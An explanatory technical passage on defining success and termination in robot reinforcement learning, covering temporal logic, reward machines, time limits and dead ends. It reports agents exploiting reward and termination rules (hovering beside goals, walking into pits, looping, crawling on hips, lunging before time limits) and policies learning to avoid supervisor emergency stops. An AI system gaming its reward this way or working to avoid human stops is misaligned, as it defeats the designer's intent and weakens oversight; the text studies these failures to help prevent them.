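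Ge and colleagues trained their policies by imitation, so the success criterion affected only which policy looked better. In reinforcement learning, the choice of criterion can affect the final policy even when the reward is based on something else. Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, trained policies for household tasks with detailed hand-written rewards, then kept the saved version of each policy with the highest success-once rate. A version that reached the goal slightly less often but maintained it more reliably would not have been kept.

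### A notation for time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Engineers originally used it to verify computer systems. Its basic statements, such as g for "the can is in the target set", are true or false at each step. Formulas combine these statements using ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and four symbols for time: F for "eventually", G for "always", X for "at the next step", and U for "until".

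| Formula | In words | For the can |
|---|---|---|
| F g | eventually g | The can is in the target set at some step |
| F G g | eventually always g | The can reaches the target set at some point and then never leaves |
| ¬b U g | not b until g | The arm doesn't bump the pot (b) before the can is in place |
| F (a ∧ F b) | a, then later b | The robot grasps the can (a) and lets go of it afterwards (b) |

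Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate some standard control problems into LTL formulas. Getting a car up a hill is F goal, keeping a pole from ever falling is G up, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up.

A designer using this notation has to settle details that ordinary language leaves open. The formula ¬b U g fails if the can never arrives, even if the arm never touches the pot. It also allows the arm to bump the pot once the can is in place. The formula F (a ∧ F b) holds if a and b are true at the same step. To require b strictly later, the designer has to write F (a ∧ X F b).

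In LTL, the once criterion is F g, and a three-step hold is F (g ∧ X g ∧ X X g). The at-end criterion has no exact equivalent, because LTL describes infinite sequences, which have no last step. The closest formula is F G g, but no finite episode can confirm it, because a can that has stood beside the pot for 200 steps might still fall over at step 201.

### Why an ordered task needs memory

A test of the final state can't distinguish a can that was carried from one that was pushed. A *Markov reward*, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, is based on the current state, the action and the next state. It has the same problem if both episodes finish with the same movement, such as the open gripper drawing back from a can beside the pot. The state contains everything that affects what the can will do next, which doesn't include how the can got there.

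Even a hold needs some memory, since a can that has just reached the goal looks the same as one that has been there for seven steps. *Vegetable Peeling* (2024), in which a robot hand turns an object to a new orientation, requires the object to stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the goal, with all fingertips touching it, for eight steps in a row. Without this requirement, delays and noise can leave the hand oscillating around the goal. Because the policy can't see how long the hold has lasted, the designers added the count of good steps so far, divided by eight, to its observation.

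A *reward machine* does the same for tasks with several stages. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small set of memory states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for giving reward. A *labelling function* turns each step of the simulation into a list of events, such as "grasp" or "lift", and the machine uses this list to update its memory.

For the can, "grasp" means the gripper has closed on it. "Lift" means the gripper holds it at least 3 centimetres above the table. "Place" means the gripper still holds the can, which is on the table within 5 centimetres of the target. "Release" means the gripper has opened with the can still in that position.

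| Memory state | What has happened so far | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | Nothing yet | grasp | u1 | 0 |
| u1 | Grasped | lift | u2 | 0 |
| u2 | Grasped and lifted | place | u3 | 0 |
| u3 | Grasped, lifted and placed | release | end | 1 |

The memory changes only when the listed event occurs, except that it resets to u0 if the gripper loses the can at any other point. Without this reset, a robot that had lifted the can once could drop it and drag it the rest of the way.

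In the fourth episode of the example above, the memory changes to u1 at step 2 and to u2 at step 3. It stays at u2 while the arm carries the can, then changes to u3 at step 7, and the robot earns a reward of 1 at step 8. In the three episodes with a push, the memory never leaves u0 and the reward is always 0. The robot earns its reward in the fourth episode even though the can then rolls away. A designer who wants the can to stay in place would add memory states that check for this after the release.

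The policy has to receive the memory state as well as the scene, because the best action in the same scene can depend on the memory state. Suppose the gripper is holding the can on the table, right beside the pot. If the memory state is u3, the robot should let go. If it is u1, the robot has dragged the can there and should lift it before putting it down again. Once the policy receives both, the reward depends only on the policy's inputs, and any standard learning algorithm will work.

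The memory also lets an agent learn more from each attempt. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but their method also works out what the same step would have earned with coffee in hand. The robot therefore learns the way to the office before it has found the coffee.

Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each stage and can get stuck with a poor solution. The policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even when using another would shorten the whole trip. A grasping policy trained this way might choose the quickest grip, even if that grip makes the can harder to place.

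Reward machines have two main limits. A machine has a fixed number of memory states, so it can count to eight, for example, but can't count indefinitely. Someone also has to supply the labelling function, which is harder on a real robot, where a camera has to detect whether the can has left the table.

### Scoring a sequence of stages

Benchmarks with ordered tasks usually apply the once criterion to each stage. *PAIR* (2026) describes CALVIN as a set of 1,000 chains of five tasks, scored by how many tasks in each chain the robot completes in a row. Some tasks in *ManipScope* (2026) require actions in a particular order, and the benchmark records a success when the conditions are met during the episode.

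Even small failure rates compound when a task has many stages. In one of Shukla and colleagues' tasks, a robot picks up five objects and puts each one somewhere else. In the apartments used for training, picking succeeded 81.75 per cent of the time and placing 65.77 per cent. If the ten stages were independent, the robot would finish all of them in (0.8175 × 0.6577)⁵, or about 4.5 per cent, of attempts. The actual rate was lower than such an estimate. Shukla and colleagues suggest that one stage may leave the robot badly positioned for the next, or that the robot may disturb objects it has already placed. Both could plausibly result from starting the next stage as soon as the current one meets its success criteria, because a grip that is about to slip still counts as a successful pick.

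### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A better Markov reward cannot always remove the need for extra memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. A task can be defined, for example, as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses that task if it makes every policy in the set better than every policy outside it.

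A variant of one of their examples shows why this can fail. A robot goes back and forth between two tables and picks up a can at each, with either its left or its right arm. To spread the wear, the designer wants it to use one arm at the first table and the other arm at the second, and it doesn't matter which is which. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the total discounted reward at the first table for always using the left or the right arm there, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the same for the second table. The values of the four possible policies then satisfy

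$$\underbrace{(x_L + y_R) + (x_R + y_L)}_{\text{different arms}} = \underbrace{(x_L + y_L) + (x_R + y_R)}_{\text{same arm}}$$

The two sides contain the same four terms, so they are equal. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger, so no choice of rewards can produce that ordering.

The result is less restrictive than it sounds. A designer who would accept either arrangement can pick one, say left at the first table and right at the second, and reward only that. The robot then behaves acceptably, although it loses a freedom the designer was willing to give it. Memory also solves the problem, because a robot that remembers which arm it used last can earn a reward for switching. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample themselves by constructing a richer state.

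Tasks of this kind are not rare in small test cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly all settings, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with no matching reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It requires a finite environment that the designer knows completely, which is far from the case for a robot with a camera.

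### What finite training cannot guarantee

Writing the task in temporal logic avoids the limits of Markov rewards but makes learning harder to guarantee. Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee, after a finite number of steps, that its policy is probably close to the best possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide the formula. This is true of a three-step hold that starts at step 1, but not of "eventually g" or "eventually always g".

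Their argument uses a robot with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with a small probability p on each press, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which is which. If it keeps pressing the right button, it is certain to reach the goal eventually, and if it keeps pressing the wrong one, it never will. But it learns nothing until a press has some effect, and the chance of seeing any effect in N presses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 presses, this chance is about 63 per cent if p is 0.001, but only 0.1 per cent if p is one in a million. However long the training lasts, p can be so small that the robot will probably never see an effect in that time.

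A time limit removes the difficulty by changing the task. If the robot must reach the goal within 200 steps and p is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only 0.02 per cent of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the success rate by at most 0.02 percentage points. For the same reason, the criteria in this section are learnable in principle when an episode has a fixed length.

Other methods keep the original formula and translate it into a reward with adjustable settings. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several of these methods. The best policy for the translated reward is also best for the formula only as the settings approach a limit they can never reach, so with any settings a designer can use, the robot may be learning a slightly different task from the one in the formula.

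## What ends the episode

An agent receives no further rewards or penalties once an episode terminates, so termination lowers its total reward if it would otherwise have kept collecting positive rewards, and raises that total if it would have kept collecting penalties. A rule for ending episodes therefore creates an incentive even when it comes with no reward or penalty of its own.

The direction of this incentive depends on where the designer puts the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose the designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step, and an episode lasts T steps. The return from the start then changes by

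$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If all episodes have the same length T, adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the policy can influence T, a positive c rewards it for making episodes longer and a negative c for making them shorter.

### Hovering beside the goal

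Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot earns 0.9 per step for holding the can just outside the target set, and the episode terminates when the can enters it. With γ = 0.99, holding the can there for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99), or 90. Let B be the reward for the step on which the can enters. If the robot hovers for n steps and then finishes, its return is

$$90\,(1-0.99^n) + 0.99^n B$$

This is a weighted average of 90 and B, and the weight on 90 grows with every step of waiting. The robot therefore does best to finish at once if B is more than 90, and to wait as long as possible if B is less. A bonus of 50 would teach the robot to hover, even though it is much larger than the reward of 0.9 per step. The threshold rises to 900 if γ is 0.999. A time limit doesn't lower the threshold, because a robot that can observe the time could hover until the last step and then collect the bonus.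 The incentive is the same whether code, a person or a learned success detector ends the episode.

A Meta-World user raised this problem in an online discussion, *Why is success not a criterion in the reward function?* The user wanted to end each episode at the first success, but expected that agents would then stay close to the goal without reaching it. The user didn't report a trained agent doing this, but the arithmetic supports the concern. The only reply pointed out that the rewards for some tasks, such as assembly, do include success.

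The user also asked for a repair that would work in all 50 Meta-World tasks without changing each one by hand. If the designer knows the largest possible single-step reward, a success bonus greater than that reward divided by 1 − γ is enough. Alternatively, the designer could let the episode continue after success, so that the agent keeps earning reward while the can is inside the target set. Making every step reward negative would also remove the agent's reason to hover, but it would give the agent a reason to look for other ways to end the episode.

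### Failure as a way out

A small grid shows when failure becomes the best exit. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a grid of five by five cells. The goal is eight steps away and earns 10. Two pits, each four steps away, also end the episode. Every other step costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. If falling into a pit earns R, the two routes are worth

$$\text{pit: } -0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2) + \gamma^3 R = 0.857R - 0.285$$

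$$\text{goal: } -0.1\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^6) + 10\gamma^7 = 6.380$$

The returns from the pit and the goal are equal at R = 7.774. Above this value, the best policy is to walk into a pit. When R is between 7.774 and 10, this is true even though the goal gives a larger reward, because the pit is closer.

The tool sets R to −10 by default, but students can edit it. With R = 20, the agent learned to end in a pit in all ten training runs, which is the correct solution to the reward as written. With R = 5, it also ended in a pit in all ten runs, although the pit route is then worth only 4.0. This time the agent had failed to explore: it came across a pit first, and because falling in ended the episode, it rarely got far enough to learn the value of the goal. Both failures produce the same behavior, so Jueng could tell them apart only by computing the best policy exactly, which is easy with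 25 cells but not with a robot and a camera.

A large penalty per step can have the same effect as a reward for failing. If the penalty for falling into a pit is still 10 but the penalty per step is 4.9 instead of 0.1, the pit becomes the better route because it saves four steps. A minimum-time reward carries this risk whenever an episode can end in failure.

### Learned rewards that never change sign

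Designers can see the sign of a reward they write by hand, but in *adversarial imitation learning* the reward comes from a neural network. This network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from an expert's demonstration rather than from the learner. The reward is higher when the learner's behaviour looks more like the expert's. One common formula for the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that both formulas bias the learner towards longer or shorter episodes, regardless of what the expert did.

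Their example has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and on to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner could instead go from the middle back to the start, return to the middle and only then finish. Against this learner, an ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from start to middle, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With the positive formula and natural logarithms, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

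$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 = 1.78$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 = 2.44$$

The detour has a higher return than the expert's route, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward move as one the expert never makes. The policy gets no reward for that move, but it collects the first move's reward twice. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the first move's reward were less than about 2 per cent of the last move's, and it is 63 per cent.

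Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this *survival bias* and show that it doesn't depend on the size of the example. Suppose every expert move earns R and every other move earns 0. One move from the end, the learner can finish and earn R, or it can alternate between wrong and right moves forever, which is worth γR/(1 − γ²). Looping is worth more than finishing for any γ above 0.618, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

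With log D as the reward, every step gives a negative reward, so the learner has an incentive to end the episode. Jena and colleagues call this *termination bias*. It helps if the learner can end the episode only by completing the task, but it can do harm if the episode can end in another way.

Either bias can make an algorithm look skilled when it happens to suit the task. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) therefore built two tests from the three-state example. The agent can move between the first two states for ten steps, or leave early for the third, which ends the episode. The agent should stay in the version where every step earns +1 and leave in the version where every step earns −1. An unbiased algorithm should copy the expert in both.

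Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of the same imitation algorithm, each with 15 random seeds. Two implementations matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random choice when leaving was right. The third did the opposite. A researcher who tried only one implementation on one task could have concluded that the algorithm worked perfectly or that it didn't work at all.

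They also tested an algorithm that learns its reward from pairwise comparisons of short clips. All clips were the same length and every step had the same true reward, so each comparison was a tie and the algorithm learned nothing from it. Some runs still reached expert level because their random initial reward happened to favour the right choice.

### Giving the ending a value

The cause of both biases is that the learner gets exactly 0 for everything after the ending, while the discriminator decides what every earlier step is worth. Kostrikov and colleagues repaired this with an *absorbing state*, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Textbooks use absorbing states with a reward of 0 as a notational convenience. Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator set the reward instead. If the last real step earns $r_{\text{last}}$ and every step in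 the absorbing state earns $r_{\text{abs}}$, the return from the last real step becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}$$

In practice, they add a number to the state, which is 1 after the episode ends and 0 before, and include absorbing states in both the expert's and the learner's data. If the expert's episodes end, the learner earns a reward for ending its own, because doing so resembles expert behaviour. With D = 1/2 and γ = 0.99, the positive formula makes the time after the ending worth about 69 instead of 0, so the learner no longer loses reward by finishing. Calculating this sum directly with the closed formula on the right was much less stable than letting the algorithm learn it step by step.

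They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another, using 600 demonstrations people recorded in virtual reality. The arm failed completely with the positive formula and no repair, but with the repair it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

The repair works less well when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues compared reward formulas in five grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates in per cent, from 20 test episodes for each of three training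 runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned value for the ending | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Positive or negative | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The repaired version opened the red door in only 26 per cent of episodes, about as often as an agent choosing at random would. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so the agent gets the same large reward there whichever door it opens. The discriminator can identify a wrong door only from the final move, and the reward for that move is small compared with the long sum of rewards that follows. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the repaired algorithm, which learns only from fresh attempts, so the original might have done better.

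The last row of the table uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a move looks more like the expert's than the learner's and negative otherwise. Jena and colleagues prove that this formula favours neither looping nor quitting, provided that the discriminator is always right about which moves are the expert's. But Kostrikov and colleagues argue that it can favour quitting early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell a clumsy learner from an expert. Nearly all rewards are then negative, so the learner often finds it best to end the episode quickly. The grid tasks took the expert only about ten steps and came with 1,000 demonstrations, which probably made it easier for the learner to recover from such a start.

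Termination bias harmed performance in these tasks less than the theory might suggest. Agents with the always-negative reward still succeeded in at least 83 per cent of episodes, because the discriminator also gave them useful information about which moves to make. When Jena and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant penalty, success fell to 38 per cent in GoToDoor, where the agent headed for the nearest door, and to zero in RedBlueDoors.

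### A fall as the end of the attempt

In simulated walking, an episode usually ends when the robot falls, and a policy can learn a good deal from this rule alone. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot with a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave D = 1/2 for every state and action, so the robot earned the same positive reward at every step. The robot could learn only from the fact that falling ended the reward. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a policy trained to copy the expert's demonstrations directly.

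Designers often deliberately add a reward for each step the episode continues, called a *survival bonus*. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged robot with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, in addition to a reward for moving forward, and excluded the bonus when they scored the results. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the robot fell forward and never discovered a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced without taking a step. At their discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever is worth 500 in bonuses. Walking without falling would earn the reward for moving as well, but the robot's first attempts at walking end in falls, and each fall forfeits most of the 500.

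The rule about falling can also substitute for a requirement that is missing from the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes an experiment with a humanoid robot. In the standard task, the episode ends when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and keeps the training signal clean. Otherwise, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground would collect penalties for wasted energy, which would count against its earlier good steps.

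Batra and colleagues removed the height limit while using an algorithm that searches for many different ways of moving. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot touches the ground, and had assumed that a share of zero for both feet was impossible. Without the limit, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Because the algorithm was searching for variety, we can't tell whether a search for speed alone would have settled on this movement. But the reward had never required the robot to walk on its feet, and only the height limit had ruled the movement out.

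### When time runs out

A fall is usually part of the task, but designers often add a time limit just for training. Stopping an episode after, say, 200 steps lets the agent start again from a different state and gain more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) showed what goes wrong when the algorithm treats such a limit as a real ending.

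The problem arises in algorithms that learn a *value estimate* $\hat v(s)$, a prediction of the return from state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves $\hat v(s)$ towards $r + \gamma \hat v(s')$. This is called *bootstrapping* because it uses one estimate to improve another. At a real ending, no further reward follows, so the algorithm moves the estimate towards r alone.

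Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for keeping a pole upright and could go on for ever. With γ = 0.99, the true value of its state is 100. If the episode stops every 200 steps and the algorithm treats each stop as an ending, then in one update out of 200 it learns that nothing follows. The pole looks the same at step 200 as at step 100, so the estimate settles at a compromise:

$$\hat v = 1 + \frac{199}{200} \times 0.99\,\hat v, \quad \text{which gives } \hat v \approx 67$$

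With a limit of 50 steps, it would settle at about 34. The error also varies by state, because some states come up near the limit more often than others, and this variation can change which action looks best. As the policy improves, it reaches the limit more often and in different states, so the error keeps changing during training.

The correction is to bootstrap at time limits as if the episode had continued. The target y for the estimate is then

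$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

The practical reason for reporting terminations and truncations separately is that an algorithm that receives only "done" can't choose between the two lines.

With this correction, Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The correction also helped agents reuse old experience in a grid task. Storing more past steps slowed learning badly when the algorithm treated time limits as endings, but made almost no difference when it bootstrapped at them instead. Reda and colleagues tested the correction with a different learning algorithm and found significant improvements, mainly for the robots that reached the time limit most often.

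Bootstrapping relies on reasonable value estimates for the states where episodes stop. If the agent always starts from the same place, it may never see what comes after the time limit, and its estimates there will be guesses, so Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts 90 minutes. The algorithm should then treat reaching the limit as the end of the episode, and the agent has to know how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can wait in a safe place for 0 per step or jump into a trap, which earns 1 for the jump and −1 for every step afterwards. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time can't carry out this plan, so its best option is never to jump.

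A grid with two goals is another example of how much this choice matters. Reaching one goal gives a reward of 50, and reaching the other gives 20. Each move has a penalty of 1, standing still has no penalty, and episodes end after three steps.

| How the algorithm treats the limit | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|
| As an ending, with no information about the time | Head for the nearest goal, even if it is too far away to reach |
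| As an ending, with the remaining time in the observation | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise stand still |
| As an interruption, with bootstrapping | Head for the goal that earns 50 |

The second agent is right if only three steps matter, and the third is right if the limit exists only for training. The first is wrong in both cases because it learns that goals are valuable without learning when it can't reach them.

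An agent that knows how much time remains can also learn behaviour that makes sense only under the time limit. When Pardo and colleagues gave the hopping robot the remaining time in episodes of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the episode had continued. An agent that knows the time may also take greater risks as the limit approaches.

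Some algorithms, including the one that Li and colleagues used for the can task, have no value estimate to bootstrap from, so an attempt that runs out of time with the can almost in place gets 0, the same as one that knocks the can off the table. The step limit therefore acts as a deadline in the success criterion, even if the designer chose it only to save computing time.

### When a supervisor stops the robot

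People who supervise robots often have an emergency stop, and pressing it also ends the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied how policies learn from such stops in simulation, where a program acted as the supervisor instead of a person. One of the tasks was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a marked area.

In one test, Pronovost and colleagues set the reward for a stop to zero. The policy started from an earlier policy that could already land fairly often, and the training objective included a term for staying close to it. The new policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate at landing collapsed, even though it should have stayed as it was with no reward for anything else. The algorithm treated each stop as a termination. The researchers explain that a termination cuts off all the other terms in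 the objective, and that this loss outweighed everything else.

Their repair was to treat a stop as a truncation. If e is 1 when the supervisor stops the robot and 0 otherwise, the target for the value estimate changes from −e to

$$-e + \gamma V(s')$$

The policy still receives a penalty of 1 for each stop, but it no longer loses the reward it would have earned afterward. The designer can then set how much a stop counts by changing that penalty, because ending the episode no longer adds a second penalty of unknown size.

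Even with this repair, avoiding stops is a poor substitute for doing the task. When the supervisor intervened only if the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground, a policy trained purely to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, but a policy that also had to stay close to the earlier policy learned to land.

A truncation still deprives the agent of experience. Pronovost and colleagues tested what happens when the supervisor makes mistakes, using the method that keeps the policy close to the earlier one. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the moments that called for a stop, the policy landed successfully 95 per cent of the time. When the supervisor stopped 99 per cent of good episodes, success fell to 61 per cent. Both errors weaken the signal, but a false stop also cuts off the rest of the flight, so the policy rarely got to practise the landing.

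## Turning success into reward: speed, risk and reliability

Three designers can agree on which states count as success, when to test for them and what ends the episode, and still train robots that behave differently. One might give a reward of 1 for success whenever it comes, another might make a late success worth less, and the third might give a reward of -1 for every step until the robot succeeds. A robot that always succeeds immediately does best under all three rewards, but the rewards lead to different policies when the robot can gain speed by giving up some reliability.

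### Three rewards for the same success

Let T be the step at which an episode first reaches the target set, with T = ∞ if it never does. The episode terminates on arrival.

| Reward | Return of one episode | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted success: 1 on arrival, γ = 1 | 1 if T is finite, otherwise 0 | P(T < ∞), the probability of success |
| Discounted success: 1 on arrival, γ < 1 | γ^T | E[γ^T] |
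| Minimum-time: −1 per step, γ = 1 | −T | −E[T], minus the expected arrival time |

(The definition of the return given earlier makes the exponent T − 1. The extra γ scales every policy's value equally, so it changes no comparison.)

Of the three, only undiscounted success ignores speed completely. Planning researchers use the same objective with the sign reversed. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024), for example, sets a cost of −1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step.

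Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A shoves the can towards the pot. It succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.8, and otherwise the can gets stuck behind the pot for good. Policy B carries the can and always succeeds at step 60. A's expected arrival time is infinite, so its value under the minimum-time reward is finite only with a time limit H, and is then −(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × H).

| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
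|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted success | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Discounted success, γ = 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.94 | B |
| Discounted success, γ = 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.55 | A |
| Minimum-time, limit of 200 steps | −48 | −60 | A |
| Minimum-time, limit of 400 steps | −88 | −60 | B |

With discounted success, the two policies are equally good when the discount factor γ satisfies γ^50 = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.9955. With the minimum-time reward, they are equally good when the time limit H satisfies 8 + 0.2H = 60, or H = 260. Designers often choose the discount factor to make learning stable and the time limit to save computing time, but here these choices also determine whether a robot that fails one time in five counts as better than one that never fails.

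In practice, designers often combine the minimum-time reward with a discount, which changes what it optimizes. If the algorithm treats time limits as truncations, the expected return becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]-1}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the discounted success value, shifted and rescaled, so it ranks all policies in the same order. With γ = 0.99, A is worth −27.6 and B −45.3. The total penalty for getting stuck forever is only 100, so maximizing the reward no longer minimizes expected time.

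A designer can also reward success and penalize time in the same reward function, as Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) do in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*. Adding a success bonus b to the minimum-time reward with a 200-step limit gives A a value of 0.8b − 48 and B a value of b − 60, so B is better when b is more than 60. The advantage of this version is that the designer has to choose an explicit value for success.

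### When no policy is certain to succeed

The can stuck behind the pot is a *dead end*, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal. Dead ends cause trouble in *stochastic shortest path problems*, where the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest average cost when actions have uncertain results. The minimum-time reward is the special case in which every step has a cost of 1. The standard theory assumes that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) explain in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that without such a policy, every policy may have an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs can't identify the best one. If policy B also got stuck once in a hundred attempts, the minimum-time reward without a limit would make it exactly as bad as A.

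One of their remedies is a finite penalty D for failure. If A incurs D when it gets stuck at step 10, its expected cost is 10 + 0.2D, which equals B's cost of 60 when D is 250. This is equivalent to the 260-step limit, because a robot that gets stuck at step 10 uses up another 250 steps before the limit ends the attempt. A time limit therefore acts as a penalty for failure, even if the designer never thought of it as one.

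If the penalty D applies only in dead ends, a state from which the agent can still reach the goal may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D is 100 and the only available action has a cost of 10.1, leading to the goal 10 per cent of the time and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, compared with 100 in a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent give up in any state and incur D.

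A finite penalty can also give policies the same expected cost even when one is more reliable. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, and an algorithm may return either. Kolobov and colleagues prove that with any penalty above some threshold, an optimal policy will be among the most reliable. They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, although a penalty of 500 was enough in all their test problems.

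The alternative is to put reliability first and use cost only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues proposed this, as did Teichteil-Königsbuch's *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (2012). Both find the policies with the highest probability of success, then choose the one whose successful attempts cost least on average. Teichteil-Königsbuch leaves failed attempts out of the average because their costs can distort the choice. In his example, one action earns 1 rather than incurring a cost, but leads to the goal only 5 per cent of the time. Minimising ordinary expected cost would select it over an action that leads there 95 per cent of the time.

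A criterion that leaves out failed attempts ignores the time they waste. Suppose two policies both succeed at step 10 in 80 per cent of attempts. When they fail, one gets stuck at step 10 and the other at step 100. The two are equal if only successes count. A later criterion, from Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux in *Efficient solutions for stochastic shortest path problems with dead ends*, also puts reliability first but would distinguish them. As *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains, it counts the cost of a failed attempt until the goal becomes unreachable, which gives average costs of 10 and 28.

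### Trading reliability for speed on purpose

Under criteria that put reliability first, no gain in speed, however large, can make up for a loss of reliability, however small. A robot that succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time in ten steps would rank below one that always succeeds but takes an hour. Most designers would want some trade-off, and discounted success provides one, but it also makes the policy risk-seeking.

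Policy B always arrives at step 60, while another policy arrives at step 10 half the time and at step 110 the other half. Both take 60 steps on average, so the minimum-time reward scores them equally. With γ = 0.99, discounted success gives B a value of 0.55 and the other policy 0.62. Arriving 50 steps early adds 0.36, while arriving 50 steps late subtracts only 0.22, because each further step of delay reduces the value by less than the one before.

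Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, call this attitude "risk-prone". Their own criterion keeps the discounted term but adds a constant K for reaching the goal at any time:

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] + K\,P(T<\infty)$$

With γ = 0.99, A beats B only if K is less than 0.88. They require K to be more than 1 for this form of the criterion, so B is the better policy.

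The best policy under this criterion changes during an episode. Because the discounted term shrinks as time passes and K doesn't, the robot should take risks for speed at first and become more careful later. After enough time, it should choose only actions with the highest probability of success. The policy therefore has to depend on the elapsed time, which the camera image doesn't show.

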